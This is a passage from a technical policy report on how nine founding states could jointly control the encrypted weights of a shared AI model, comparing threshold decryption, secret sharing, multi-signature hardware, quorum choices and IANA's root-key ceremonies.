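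The version they do open has no such protection, because the machine that combines the partial decryptions obtains the whole data key and then the readable weights. In principle, the founders could also keep the data key in shares and run the AES decryption as a joint computation. But AES works on blocks of 16 bytes, so a 500-gigabyte model would take about 31 billion joint computations, and the result would still be a readable file on somebody's machine.

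This simple form of ElGamal also has a weakness that a founder could use to trick the keyholders. Suppose a founder has the stored value 169 and wants K without permission. It multiplies 169 by 13, which gives 20 modulo 311, and presents 20 as part of the encrypted key for a small, harmless model. The keyholders agree to open that model, and their partial decryptions combine to 195. The founder divides 195 by the public key, 224, and gets 105, the number that unlocks K. The usual remedy is for the encrypting machine to attach a proof, tied to the file's name, that it knew r. Keyholders refuse any request without a valid proof, and a founder who has only altered someone else's value cannot produce one.

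### Multi-signature approval

With multi-signature approval, a device holds the complete key and is programmed to use it only when enough keyholders have signed an order. Each keyholder has their own signing key, which can authorise an order but cannot decrypt anything.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes this kind of control for AI chips. A small processor attached to each chip, in a tamper-resistant enclosure, would enforce rules about what the chip may compute. The rules could change only if enough stakeholders, named in advance, authorised it. Different changes could need different stakeholders. An update could also alter the rules for later updates, so founders who adopted such a system would have to decide whether six of them could lower the quorum to five.

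The device can enforce much more detailed rules than secret sharing can. Six founders could sign an order to decrypt one version of a model, inside one data centre, for 30 days. Someone who obtains the data key through threshold decryption faces no such limits. If each founder signs separately, the order also records who approved it. With a threshold signature, the founders jointly produce one ordinary-looking signature, which a simpler device can check but which may not show which six took part.

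This approach depends entirely on the security of the device. As with a locked warhead, bypassing the lock is enough, since anyone who extracts the key needs no signatures. Petrie and Aarne describe a common attack on the similar check that chips make before they run new firmware, their built-in low-level software. The attacker replaces the firmware, then disturbs the chip's voltage just as it verifies the signature. A chip without protection against this can wrongly accept the signature. Threshold decryption has no such check to bypass, because combining five partial decryptions when six are needed gives the wrong answer.

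All the founders can also lose access to the model if the only device holding the key breaks or its host seizes it. A backup device solves that, but it holds another complete copy of the key that someone could steal.

| Tool | What it hides | What it authorises | What the founders must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shamir's secret sharing | The key, from any group smaller than the quorum | Nothing in particular: a quorum gets the key and can do anything with it | The dealer, the honesty of each keyholder, and the machine that recovers the key |
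| Verifiable secret sharing | The same | The same | The dealer to forget the secret, and the machine that recovers the key |
| Distributed key generation | The private key, even from those who made it | Nothing: it only creates the key | That no quorum colludes |
| Threshold decryption | The private key, even while keyholders use it | The decryption of one particular data key | That no quorum colludes, and the machine that receives the data key |
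| Multi-signature approval | Nothing: the device has to hide the key | Any act that the device's program allows, with conditions | The device, its maker, its program and its host |

The founders could combine these tools by using threshold decryption to send a data key only to a device that requires signed orders before it runs the model. An attacker who broke into the device before the founders approved a decryption would find no key in it, and after they approved one, the device could still limit what its users do. The founders would rely on the device only while it holds the weights.

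### Encrypted weights and quantum computers

A thief who copies encrypted weights today can keep them until better attacks exist, and any founder can do the same with its own copy. The best-known future threat is a large quantum computer, which could solve the discrete logarithm problem and so calculate the ElGamal private key x from the public key h without any shares. The six-of-nine rule would then protect none of the files encrypted with that key.

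The weak point is the small encrypted data key stored beside the weights, and the other parts of the system are safer. The best known quantum search would still need about 2^128 steps to find a 256-bit AES key, which is far out of reach. Shamir's shares don't depend on any computational problem, although someone could record them on their way to the keyholders if they were sent under weak encryption. Pedersen's published values are also safe, but this helps little once the founders publish an ElGamal public key.

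How much this matters depends on how long the weights stay valuable. A model from 2026 may seem weak in 2040, when states will probably have much better ones. But if it could help someone design a weapon in 2026, it could still do so in 2040.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has already standardised a quantum-resistant method, ML-KEM, for ordinary, single-owner encryption. ML-KEM lets two parties establish a secret key over an open channel and relies on a different mathematical problem. *A Hybrid Post-Quantum Encryption Architecture with Self-Hosted Key Management* (2026) uses the strongest version, ML-KEM-1024, in a cloud storage system for small businesses, where it protects only the AES data key, much as a public key would in the founders' system. The public key and the encrypted value are each about 1,568 bytes.

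Sharing an ML-KEM private key among several keyholders is much harder than sharing an ElGamal key, because ML-KEM has a defence against altered ciphertexts like the one in the ElGamal trick above. *KyFrog* (2025) explains that schemes of this family use hashing and re-encryption for this defence. The recipient decrypts the value, encrypts it again and checks that the result matches. One owner can do this almost instantly, but a group would have to do it without any member seeing the intermediate values, and hash functions scramble their inputs in ways that make joint computation slow. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) describes the step from a threshold version of ML-KEM's inner encryption scheme to full threshold ML-KEM as "impractically expensive".

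The founders can avoid the problem by giving up the shared private key. For each new version of the model, the encrypting machine would split the data key with Shamir's scheme and encrypt each founder's share with that founder's ML-KEM public key. The nine encrypted shares would add about 14 kilobytes to the weights file. To open the file, six founders would decrypt their shares and send them to the chosen machine. No step requires a joint computation, and a quantum computer that broke ElGamal would not help an attacker. The encrypting machine acts as the dealer, but it already has the data key, and Pedersen's checks would expose bad shares.

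The main disadvantage is that when a founder joins or leaves, the others have to replace the shares for every stored version instead of just one set. For a project that keeps only a few versions, this design looks simpler and safer than threshold ElGamal.

### Where the standards stand

NIST has no finished standard for threshold decryption yet. Its list of threshold publications begins in 2019, and in January 2026 it issued a call by Brandão and Peralta inviting teams to submit specifications, working code and performance tests. NIST wants to collect reference material that may lead to recommendations, and it expects its first report on the submissions in about 2027.

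By October 2026 the NIST project page listed 60 preview entries. About 40 involve signatures, while only seven include public-key encryption or decryption. At least five of those seven are designed to resist quantum computers. Amber and Adamas use lattices, the same area of mathematics as ML-KEM. THQC is a threshold version of HQC, which NIST has chosen for a future standard, and Kea relies on isogenies, which are maps between elliptic curves. Holocron uses fully homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data while it stays encrypted. The previews are plans, limited by the call to six pages of main text, and outside experts have yet to examine most of the complete designs. The call set 19 October 2026 as the deadline for complete submissions, but NIST later said it would confirm the deadlines only after the last preview talks, in mid-October.

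Brandão and Peralta also warn that NIST plans to disallow quantum-vulnerable public-key encryption by 2035, except in hybrids where an attacker has to break both an older scheme and a quantum-resistant one. Founders who wanted the convenience of threshold ElGamal could therefore use it for one half of the data key and protect the other half with separately encrypted shares. An attacker would need both halves, but the founders would again have to manage shares for every version.

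The call's security rules address the founders' fear of a single-member veto less well than their other fear. Every submission must include a proof that dishonest participants cannot break the essential secrecy, even if they depart from the agreed steps. However, a scheme may let a dishonest participant halt the operation if its designers do not consider availability critical. A company that shares a signing key among its own servers may be able to accept that. For the founders, it could restore the veto that the six-of-nine rule was meant to remove, because one member could join the quorum, sabotage the decryption and deny it. They would need a scheme that identifies the saboteur, so that the others could try again with a different founder. The call describes this property, "identifiable abort", as "of particular interest" but does not require it.

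## Choosing how many keyholders must agree

If any m of n keyholders can decrypt the weights, any n − m + 1 can block decryption. Raising m by one therefore lowers the number needed to block by one. With nine keyholders, for example, raising the quorum from six to seven would let three keyholders block decryption instead of four.

The quorum m must be at least 2 so that no state can decrypt alone, and at most n − 1 so that no state can block decryption alone. Two states cannot meet both conditions, because either each can decrypt alone or each has a veto. Three states can, but only with a 2-of-3 quorum.

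By the same reasoning, a group of g states can neither decrypt on its own nor block decryption if the quorum m is at least g + 1 and at most n − g. With nine founders, a quorum of 3 to 7 prevents any pair from doing either, and a quorum of 4 to 6 does the same for any group of three. For groups of four, only a quorum of 5 works. No quorum works for groups of five, because a majority can always either decrypt or block. With Forethought's quorum of six, any three founders can do neither, but any four can block.

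### Lost and stolen shares

Suppose that each founder's share has a 10% chance of being unavailable when needed, because the founder has lost it, cannot be reached or refuses. Suppose also that one founder's problems have no bearing on another's. A six-of-nine quorum fails if at least four shares are unavailable. The chance that exactly four are unavailable is 126 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9⁵, or 0.74%, where 126 is the number of ways to pick four founders out of nine. Adding the chances for five to nine unavailable shares gives 0.83%.

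The calculation for theft is similar. If an attacker has a 10% chance of obtaining each share, again independently, the chance of getting at least six is about 0.006%.

| Quorum | Founders needed to block | Chance that the founders cannot reach the quorum | Chance that an attacker gets a quorum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 5 | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| 6 of 9 | 4 | 0.8% | 0.006% |
| 7 of 9 | 3 | 5.3% | 0.0003% |
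| 8 of 9 | 2 | 23% | 0.000008% |
| 9 of 9 | 1 | 61% | 0.0000001% |

The 10% figures are illustrative, not estimates of how often governments lose or leak keys, and the results depend heavily on them. If each share had a 20% chance of being unavailable, six-of-nine would fail 8.6% of the time, ten times as often as at 10%. The comparison between quorums is less sensitive to the rates chosen. Requiring every keyholder to agree is a bad idea at almost any realistic failure rate. In 2025, an association of cryptographers had to repeat an election because it needed the keys of all three trustees and one had lost theirs.

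Shamir recommended setting n = 2k − 1, where n is the number of shares and k is the quorum, which gives a quorum of five for nine shares. The founders could then lose any four shares and still recover the key, and a thief who got four of the remaining five would learn nothing about it. A quorum of six tolerates only three lost shares but protects the key even if five leak. That seems a reasonable tradeoff for model weights, because a stolen model can't be recalled and an unreachable founder may come back. It is less attractive if the shares are permanently lost.

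### Founders that act together

The assumption of independence is hard to defend for these nine. The five English-speaking founders belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. They might use the same security products, trust the same intelligence or follow the American lead in a crisis.

In the extreme case, whatever happens to one of the Five Eyes' five shares happens to all of them, with a single probability of 10%. An attacker who gets those five needs only one more, from the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea or Germany. The chance of getting at least one of those four is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, so the chance of getting a quorum is 0.1 × 0.34, or about 3.4%. That is over 500 times the figure for independent founders. The chance that the quorum fails also rises, from 0.8% to about 10%, because the Five Eyes can block a quorum on their own.

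The other four can block too, if they all refuse. Six-of-nine then works like an uneven treaty between two groups. The Five Eyes need to win over only one of the four, whereas the four need two of the Five Eyes and would get none if the alliance held together.

The true figures probably lie between the two cases, but correlation also creates a minimum risk that raising the quorum cannot remove. If all nine founders kept their shares on the same model of device, and there was a 1% chance of a flaw that exposed every share, the risk of compromise would be at least 1% whether the quorum was two or nine. Thieves have emptied cryptocurrency wallets by getting past several approvers with a single attack. Adding keyholders helps only to the extent that the new ones fail for different reasons.

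### Where the votes and the keys disagree

The US can block the two-thirds vote that Forethought requires for releasing the weights, but it cannot stop six other founders from decrypting them. Of the 84 possible groups of six among the nine founders, 28 exclude the US, and any of those groups could decrypt the weights after losing the vote.

In the other direction, the two rules are consistent as long as major decisions also need the consent of two thirds of the founders, because the six founders behind any such decision have enough shares to carry it out. The draft treaty drops that condition, so the US could add about 15 percentage points from non-founding countries to its own 52 and approve a release that all eight other founders opposed, and only the key shares would prevent the release.

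American voting power may also exceed 52%. Non-founding members can buy 23% of the equity, but companies that buy it get no votes. If companies bought all of it and the project counted only equity that carries votes, the US would hold 52 of 77 points, or 67.5%, enough to meet the two-thirds requirement alone.

The mismatch comes from counting states in one rule and money in the other. A footnote in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of the proposal, suggests using Shamir's secret sharing or something similar for the weights. The basic form of Shamir's scheme gives each founder one equal share.

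Dividing the key shares in proportion to votes doesn't solve the problem. The founders hold 67 points of equity, 52 for the US and 15 for the other eight. If decryption required two thirds of those 67 points, the US could decrypt alone. If it required two thirds of all 100 points, and the eight had equal stakes, all nine founders would have to agree, so each would have a veto. The designers therefore have to choose the key rule separately from the voting rule, then decide what the treaty should require when the two conflict.

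### Giving some founders more shares

*Crucial and Redundant Shares and Compartments in Secret Sharing* (2019) illustrates the use of extra shares with a company vault that takes five shares to open. The owner has five shares, each manager has three and each shift leader has one, so the owner can open it alone, two managers can open it together, and a manager can open it with two shift leaders.

Suppose the US receives four shares and the other eight founders one each, with eight of the twelve shares needed to decrypt. The US could decrypt with any four others. Without the US, all eight would have to take part, so the US could block decryption with the help of one ally. This comes much closer to the voting rule while leaving the allies a last resort if the US cuts them off.

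The Five Eyes would hold exactly eight shares between them and could decrypt without anyone else. Raising the quorum to nine would prevent that, but the other eight founders could then never decrypt without the US. With this allocation of shares, no quorum avoids both problems.

Extra shares also concentrate the risk, because a thief who broke into one American vault could get half the quorum. Simmons (1990), in *How to (Really) Share a Secret*, made the related objection that weighted shares require the most privileged members to protect the most secret information. He was thinking partly of people who had to memorise their shares, but a state with a secure device could easily store four 32-byte shares. It could also keep them at four sites, which would make theft harder but would not stop the government from using or withholding all four at once.

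Very uneven weights can require many shares. If the eight other founders again have equal stakes, the dealer would have to give the US 416 shares and each of the others 15 to reproduce the founders' equity exactly. *Verifiable Weighted Secret Sharing* (2025) notes that the overhead of the usual method grows with a party's weight multiplied by the security level, and proposes a checkable scheme that avoids the multiplication. *Swiper* (2023) instead rounds the weights to small whole numbers. For nine parties, its formula guarantees that at most 12 shares are needed to ensure that any group with less than a third of the weight holds less than half of the shares.

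With a quorum of half the shares, any group with more than two thirds of the weight can decrypt and any group with less than a third cannot, but whether a group in between can decrypt depends on how the weights are rounded to shares. That uncertainty may be acceptable for a payment network with thousands of members, but nine governments negotiating over a powerful model would want to know exactly which combinations of members can open it. With only nine parties, they can list those combinations.

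### Requiring support from both groups

Simmons also described a rule better suited to rivals. A treaty might require two members of a Russian control team and two of an American team to agree before some action could take place. Additional Russians could not make up for a missing American. Cryptographers call each team a compartment.

The founders could combine this with an overall quorum. *Hash function based secret sharing scheme designs* (2011) gives an example that requires at least one participant from every compartment and four in total. A sensible version for the founders would require six of the nine, including at least two of the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

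Shamir's method is enough to build this. In the small example modulo 31, the key is 7. The machine that encrypts the weights picks a random number, say 20, and calculates a second number, 18, so that the two add up to the key (20 + 18 = 38, which is 7 modulo 31). It then splits 20 among all nine founders with a quorum of six, and splits 18 among the four with a quorum of two. The Five Eyes and Japan could recover 20, but they would know nothing about 18, so every possible key would still be equally likely.

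The table compares this rule with the others, using the same 10% figures.

| Rule | Quorum fails, independent founders | Attacker succeeds, independent founders | Quorum fails, Five Eyes together | Attacker succeeds, Five Eyes together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any six of nine | 0.8% | 0.006% | 10.0% | 3.4% |
| Four shares for the US, one for each other founder, quorum of eight | 5.7% | 0.05% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
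| Three of the Five Eyes and three of the other four | 6.0% | 0.003% | 14.7% | 0.04% |
| Any six, including two of the other four | 1.0% | 0.006% | 10.3% | 0.5% |

The last rule looks like the best compromise. It reduces the damage from a failure across the whole Five Eyes by a factor of more than six and reduces availability only slightly. However, it would take only three of the four chip-supply countries to block decryption, instead of all four. Separate quorums for the two groups would protect better against theft, but would let two of the four block decryption, which is a lot of power for two states to hold over nine.

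Whether the United States should have a veto is still an open question. The machine could easily give it one by adding a third random number that only the US holds. But the allies would have no protection against the US cutting off their access, and if the US lost its share, nobody could unlock the model.

A less absolute version is possible if the founders generate a private key together. *A Protocol to Set Up Shared Secret Schemes* (Ingemarsson and Simmons, 1991) describes a method for participants who do not trust each other or any outside dealer. Each contributes a secret number to the key, as in distributed key generation, but at first all of them must take part to recover it. Each participant then decides which groups of the others may act in its place and splits its number among them.

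If every founder lets any six of the other eight rebuild its number, the result is six-of-nine again. If the US instead requires all eight others to rebuild its number, any six founders that include the US can still decrypt, but decrypting without the US takes all eight others. The US might find it easier to accept being overruled by all eight of its closest partners than by six of them.

The procedure stops others from choosing a founder's representatives, but it also lets any founder keep a veto by refusing to delegate. Before putting money or data into the project, the allies would need a treaty requiring every founder to hand out shares, with Feldman's checks to show that the shares were genuine.

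### Approvals that expire

The most detailed analysis of quorums for AI is in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025). It concerns who should have to sign new rules for the small processors that would supervise AI chips, not keys to model weights.

In their basic design, a few major states or blocs must all approve any change. They prefer this to a k-of-n vote because a supermajority could gang up on one state, for example by slowing down a type of chip used mainly by that state. They therefore expect any major state to negotiate for enough votes to block changes alone. They put this number of votes at n − k, but it should be n − k + 1, because under a six-of-nine rule, three refusals still leave the six signatures needed.

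Under consensus, the approver most willing to take risks decides how strict the rules can be, and agreement takes longer as the group grows. Aarne and Petrie see some appeal in a supermajority rule that could restrain a single overpowerful state, and think governments might accept it if they were unsure which state that would be. But in a project where the US supplies half the data centres and over half the money, they would know it was the US.

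The argument for requiring consensus on chip rules is weaker when applied to model weights. If one approver vetoes a new chip rule, the old rules stay in force and the chips keep working, whereas one founder who vetoes decryption leaves everyone without a model. The harm from a veto depends on what happens when the parties fail to agree, and the hardware papers are more useful on that question.

In Aarne and Petrie's design, each set of rules expires, perhaps after three months, and a chip that has not received a newer set locks itself. This forces users to install updates. But it would also let any approver shut down every chip by refusing to sign the next version, so a smaller number of approvers, such as a majority, can extend the current rules unchanged.

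It is hard to choose how many approvers an extension should need. If one approver is enough, it could agree to stricter rules in public and then secretly extend the old ones in its own data centres. If there are only three approvers and an extension needs two, any two can make demands of the third. One proposal is to keep each approver's signing key in a device that numbers everything it signs, so that nobody could secretly approve two conflicting versions, but the details need further research.

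Petrie and Aarne likewise propose a supermajority for changes to the whole system and a smaller majority for adjusting a setting within an agreed range. They would enforce updates with expiring licences, each of which would state the oldest version of the rules that a chip may still run. Shorter licence periods bring new rules into effect sooner, but operators have to renew more often.

Frequent renewal would also create a real risk of interrupting a shared model. Suppose a device holds the decrypted weights and needs a new licence every month. If six of nine founding states must sign, and each has an independent 10% chance of failing to sign each month, the chance of at least one lapse in a year is 9.6%. Requiring five signatures reduces it to 1.1%, and requiring four reduces it to below 0.1%. The founders could therefore require six signatures to start the model and only four to keep it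 running. Stopping it would then take six refusals rather than four, so a state that agreed to start the model would give up much of its power to stop it later.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the opening part of the same series, describes how a chip could accept a licence from any one of several governments, from a majority, or only from all of them. A single friendly founder can keep the model running for everyone if one licence is enough, but any founder can shut it down by refusing to sign if all must agree.

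The kill switches in Forethought's proposal might have the same effect as a nine-of-nine threshold. If any of the nine founders could trigger them alone, and each had a 10% chance of doing so by mistake or in bad faith, the chance that at least one would is 61%, the same as the failure rate for nine-of-nine. Forethought concedes that the US might not accept the kill switches. Its milder alternative is for each founder to own a fixed fraction of the chips and be able to destroy only its own, so that one founder could shrink the project but not end it.

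### What happens when nobody agrees

A chip whose licence or rules have expired could fall back on a permanent set of minimum permissions instead of locking completely. Aarne and Petrie call this a baseline ruleset and compare it to a bill of rights. It might allow any computation on a small, isolated group of chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* adds that authorities could sign certain workloads as safe in advance, such as running a specific model with specific safeguards, and chips would then always allow them.

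A state can accept being outvoted more easily if it keeps a guaranteed minimum. Aarne and Petrie doubt that this would satisfy a major power, which would not want to be shut out of research on the most advanced models indefinitely. A minimum would be more useful to states that mainly want to use a model. The nine founders could agree that an approved version, with its safeguards, would keep running in every founder's data centres during a dispute, while retraining it or exporting its weights would still need six signatures. With such a rule and their own chips, the allies could have kept their service through a suspension like the one in June 2026.

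The fallback is useful only if it is permanent, but permanence is also its main danger. According to the papers, nobody could reliably force users to fix a bug in the baseline, and people may discover how a model can be misused only long after its release. If one founder learned that the approved version could help someone build a weapon, the founders could not withdraw permission, even if they all agreed.

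## Generating the key and keeping the shares in secure hardware

Each founder needs to store a share for years without losing it or letting anyone copy it. An ordinary computer is a poor choice because an intruder could copy a 32-byte share in a moment and leave no trace. Banks and internet companies keep their most important keys in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that stores and uses keys without releasing them.

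A hardware security module (HSM) generates a key internally, from its own source of randomness. A connected computer can send it data to sign or decrypt and get back the result, but cannot read the key. The owner can set the device to work only after several operators have inserted their smartcards. If someone drills into the case or opens it, sensors trigger a circuit that erases the keys. For backups, the device exports the key in encrypted form or copies it to a matching HSM.

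If the encrypting machine gave each founder an encrypted share, as in the ML-KEM design, the founder's HSM would hold the private key that decrypts it. When the founder approved a decryption, the HSM would decrypt the share and immediately re-encrypt it for the machine that combines the shares, so the founder's officials would never see the decrypted share.

### What a certificate covers

The US government requires its departments to use cryptographic devices that meet a standard called FIPS 140-3, and many other buyers look for it too. NIST describes four increasing levels of security. The testing laboratory atsec (2019) summarises what each level requires of the hardware:

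| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components |
| 2 | An opaque case that shows signs of tampering |
| 3 | A strong case or coating, protection against probes, and sensors on covers and doors; the maker must build in protection against abnormal temperatures and voltages or test the device under them |
| 4 | Sensors around the whole device, built-in protection against abnormal conditions, and protection against deliberately induced faults |

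According to AMD's *Physical Security*, a device should immediately erase all its unprotected secrets when its sensors detect tampering. Only Level 4 specifically requires protection against induced faults, such as a voltage disturbance that can make a chip accept a false signature.

The certificate applies to a particular HSM model and its firmware. It does not cover the building, the people who hold the cards or the computer that sends the requests, and an HSM will carry out a fraudulent request if the right cards are in it. The certificate also cannot rule out that the maker weakened the device on purpose.

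The standard also does not guarantee two features that matter to the founders. ICANN's *2024 Hardware Security Module Replacement* (2024) compares the requirements in detail. Even at the standard's upper levels, operators may export keys from the device in encrypted form or in separate pieces. The device must identify each operator but need not require approval from several of them, so ICANN listed quorum support as a separate condition when selecting HSMs.

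Some founders may hesitate to rely on a certificate from an American agency. FIPS 140-3 takes its requirements from an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790, so they could have their own laboratories test the devices against that standard.

### The internet's root key

ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's domain names, runs the best-documented shared key through its IANA function. The key is part of DNSSEC, a security system that lets software check that nobody has forged the answer when a browser looks up a web address. Each level of the directory authenticates the one below it with a signature, starting with IANA's single root key. IANA uses this key to sign other keys, which the American company Verisign uses to sign the top of the directory every day.

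IANA keeps the root key in HSMs at two sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. Every working HSM contains the whole key, so either site can operate alone. ICANN relies on 21 outsiders, called trusted community representatives, to control access. Fourteen are crypto officers, seven for each site, and the other seven hold recovery shares. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires the representatives to come from separate organisations with no ties to ICANN or Verisign.

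Three of a site's seven officers must be present to activate an HSM. If every HSM failed, five of the seven recovery holders would have to combine their shares to unlock the encrypted backup. The lower quorum makes sense for routine work. If each person had an independent 30% chance of being unable to attend, a quorum of three would fail to assemble 2.9% of the time and a quorum of five 35% of the time. The higher quorum is acceptable for recovery, which should be rare and can take longer.

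Each officer has a metal key to a deposit box inside the facility, where their smartcard stays between ceremonies. The cards all have the same PIN, 11223344, which IANA publishes in its policy, so security depends on who can physically get to the cards.

### A ceremony from start to finish

IANA normally holds a signing ceremony every quarter:

1. A month or two beforehand, Verisign sends IANA a file with the public keys for the next quarter, as CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) explains. IANA publishes a draft script so that observers can follow each step.
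2. On the day, the administrator, the officers, and witnesses from inside and outside the organisation enter the facility. Staff open two safes, one with the HSMs and one with the deposit boxes.
3. The officers unlock their boxes and take out their cards, which are in sealed bags with serial numbers.
4. Staff start a computer from an operating system that IANA has published along with its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.
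5. Three officers insert their cards one at a time. Enough officers to make the quorum must stay for as long as the HSM is active.
6. The participants check that the hash of Verisign's file is correct, and the HSM signs the keys in it.
7. The participants shut down the equipment, seal everything in bags and return it to the safes. IANA sends the signatures to Verisign.

At a DNSSEC key-signing ceremony, the other participants check each step while IANA streams the event live (Schneier, 2020, *DNSSEC Keysigning Ceremony Postponed Because of Locked Safe*). For the ceremony in Culpeper on 12 November 2026, IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* provides the proposed script, a copy annotated during the event, footage from three audit cameras, the operating system and the logs.

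When IANA creates a new root key, it exports two encrypted copies for each site, seals them in bags and sends them with trusted staff. It cannot use the key until every copy has arrived. If it loses track of a copy in transit, even briefly, it must treat the key as compromised.

### When the safe or the officers are unavailable

IANA had scheduled a root key signing ceremony in El Segundo for 12 February 2020. The day before, staff doing routine maintenance could not open one of the two safes. Davies (2020), in *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40*, said IANA might move the ceremony to Culpeper. Instead, a locksmith spent two full working days drilling out the lock, according to The Register (2020). IANA fitted a new one and rescheduled the ceremony for 00:00 UTC on 16 February, three days late. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) said there was no risk to the secure elements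 of the facility.

Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020) reports that in April 2020, during the pandemic, four representatives sent their deposit-box keys to IANA, whose staff stood in for them. The staff produced enough signatures for nine months instead of three, because nobody knew when a normal ceremony would be possible.

If the officers cannot attend or send their keys in time in an emergency, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) requires staff to film the event and drill open the deposit boxes. The officers' quorum therefore does not physically stop IANA, which has the HSMs, the cards and the PIN in its own building. It mainly makes unauthorised use hard to hide, since the officers would find the drilled boxes on their next visit. This would not be enough to protect an AI model,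 because discovering a theft later would not recover the stolen copy of the weights.

IANA can also make a new root key if it loses the old one. This would not help the founders, because a new key cannot decrypt a file they encrypted with the old one.

An early proposal for the root key was closer to what the founders need. *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, a 2008 diagram on the US Commerce Department's website, shows several separate organisations each holding a share of the key. Some or all of them would have had to take part in signing. ICANN's system instead gives one operator the whole key and lets outsiders control access to it.

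### When the manufacturer stops making the device

In April 2023, IANA learned that the manufacturer of its HSM, the Keyper PLUS, would stop producing it and offer no successor. The Keyper could not export a key to another company's device, so IANA had to create a new root key to change suppliers. IANA had just generated a root key on the old hardware, and later abandoned that key. Wessels (2025) announced in *Root Zone DNSSEC Operational Update* that Verisign, which used the same model, also had to switch.

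IANA chose the Thales Luna USB HSM 7, partly for its built-in display, although it was a Level 3 device and the Keyper was certified to Level 4 under the previous version of the standard. Level 4 sensors work even when the HSM is switched off, but they need constant power, and ICANN warned that the battery supplying it could be a single point of failure.

The new root key is now in use. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* gives the dates:

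| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 April 2024 | IANA generated the new key |
| 11 January 2025 | IANA published it in the root zone |
| 11 October 2026 | The new key replaced the 2017 key for signing |
| 11 January 2027 | IANA plans to revoke the 2017 key |
| 22 March 2027 | IANA plans to remove it from the root zone |

Almost two and a half years passed between generating the key and switching to it. For the last 21 months, IANA published the new key without signing with it, so that DNS resolvers, the servers that look up addresses, could start to trust it. In July 2026, ICANN reported that over 95% of the resolvers that send back data had adopted it. At the November ceremony, IANA signed keys for the next planned phase and prepared signatures for extending the current phase or backing out. *Proposal for Root Zone KSK Algorithm Rollover* (Pavez, 2026) describes a plan to generate a root key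 that uses a different algorithm in 2027 and retire the present type by 2030.

A founder could replace its HSM more quickly because it would not have to update software around the world. The old device could decrypt the founder's share and re-encrypt it for the new one. But the founder would have to check that a device allows this before buying it, and make the switch before the old hardware failed.

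### A ceremony for nine states

The founders could adapt IANA's procedure so that no single operator controls the hardware. Each would buy and test its own HSM, generate a private key inside it, and publish the matching public key. Delegations should confirm the public keys in person, because anyone who secretly replaced a founder's key with their own would receive that founder's share.

The devices can be different models, since any HSM that supports the chosen encryption method can decrypt a share. If three manufacturers each supplied three devices, a fault that destroyed every device from one manufacturer would still leave six shares. A flaw that leaked the three shares held on one manufacturer's devices would not give an attacker a quorum.

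The randomness should come from all nine as well. If the encrypting machine chose the data key alone and its random number generator was faulty, an attacker might guess the key without needing any shares. The founders could prevent this as follows:

1. Each founder's HSM generates a random 256-bit number, and the founder publishes its hash. This stops anyone from changing their number after seeing another.
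2. The founders send their numbers to the machine under encryption. The machine checks them against the hashes and adds them together.
3. From the total, the machine derives both the data key and the random coefficients for Shamir's scheme. Predictable coefficients would let anyone calculate the key from a single share.
4. The machine encrypts the weights, then publishes nine encrypted shares and the values for checking them.
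5. Each founder checks its share and signs the record. When all nine have signed, the machine erases the data key and the numbers it used to make it.

As in distributed key generation, the total is unpredictable if at least one founder is honest. The published record would include the script, the footage, the public keys and the hashes, but would have to omit the nine numbers, because anyone could use them to calculate the data key.

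Observers could still test the machine with practice runs. It might carry out the key-making steps 20 times, and the observers would then choose 19 of the runs by lot. The founders would reveal their numbers for those runs, everyone would repeat the calculations, and the group would use the remaining run for the real key. A machine that falsified one run would escape detection only if that run was not chosen, a 5% chance. The test would not detect a machine that followed every step but secretly kept a copy, so the observers should also watch staff destroy its storage. IANA destroys its old HSMs at ceremonies, including two at each site in 2026.

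### What a host government can do

Both of the root key's sites are in the United States. Michaelson (2025), an officer for the Culpeper site, asked ICANN in *A response to "Second IANA Naming Function Review Team (IFR2) Initial Report"* to consider a site abroad and suggested Geneva or Singapore. He had no complaint about the staff, but warned that American visa and immigration rules could keep away enough representatives to prevent a quorum. ICANN's *Public Comment Summary Report* (2025) records that the review team considered the matter outside its scope and would pass it to the relevant authorities.

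If each founder keeps its HSM in its own country, no government has to admit another's officials so that they can use their share. A founder might require three of seven officials from different institutions to activate its device. This would stop one rogue official, but it would do less to stop the government itself, which can replace the officials or have the locks opened.

Some founders might prefer to keep their device abroad, for example because they fear an invasion. The host country could then seize the device, cut its power or refuse entry to its operators. Under a six-of-nine rule, the founders can lose three shares and still decrypt. A founder could therefore host two foreign devices, because six shares would remain even if it took both and withheld its own. If it hosted a third, it could block decryption alone. A country outside the project has no share of its own, so it could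 safely host three. These limits assume that the owners keep no working backup elsewhere.

| Action by the host | Result | Does six-of-nine absorb it? |
|---|---|---|
| Seizes a device, which erases itself | The share is lost | Yes, if no more than three shares are missing in total |
| Seizes a device and extracts its share | The host gains a share | Yes, if the host and its partners have no more than five |
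| Cuts a device's power | The share is unavailable, perhaps permanently if a battery runs out | Yes, within the same limit of three |
| Refuses entry to a ceremony | Delegations cannot take part there | Only if they can send their shares from home or meet elsewhere |
| Seizes the machine that combines the shares | The host may obtain the data key | No |

The risk of seizure is a reason to prefer Level 4 for devices kept abroad. ICANN decided it would respond the same way if an intruder reached a Level 3 or a Level 4 device, but ICANN can replace a compromised signing key, whereas a stolen share remains useful as long as someone has the encrypted weights. For the founders, a device that erases its share too readily is safer than one that leaks it, especially if the owner has a backup at home.

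Spreading the HSMs over nine territories would not protect the machine that combines the shares, because its host could wait until six shares had arrived and then seize it.

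## Hardware that its maker may have subverted

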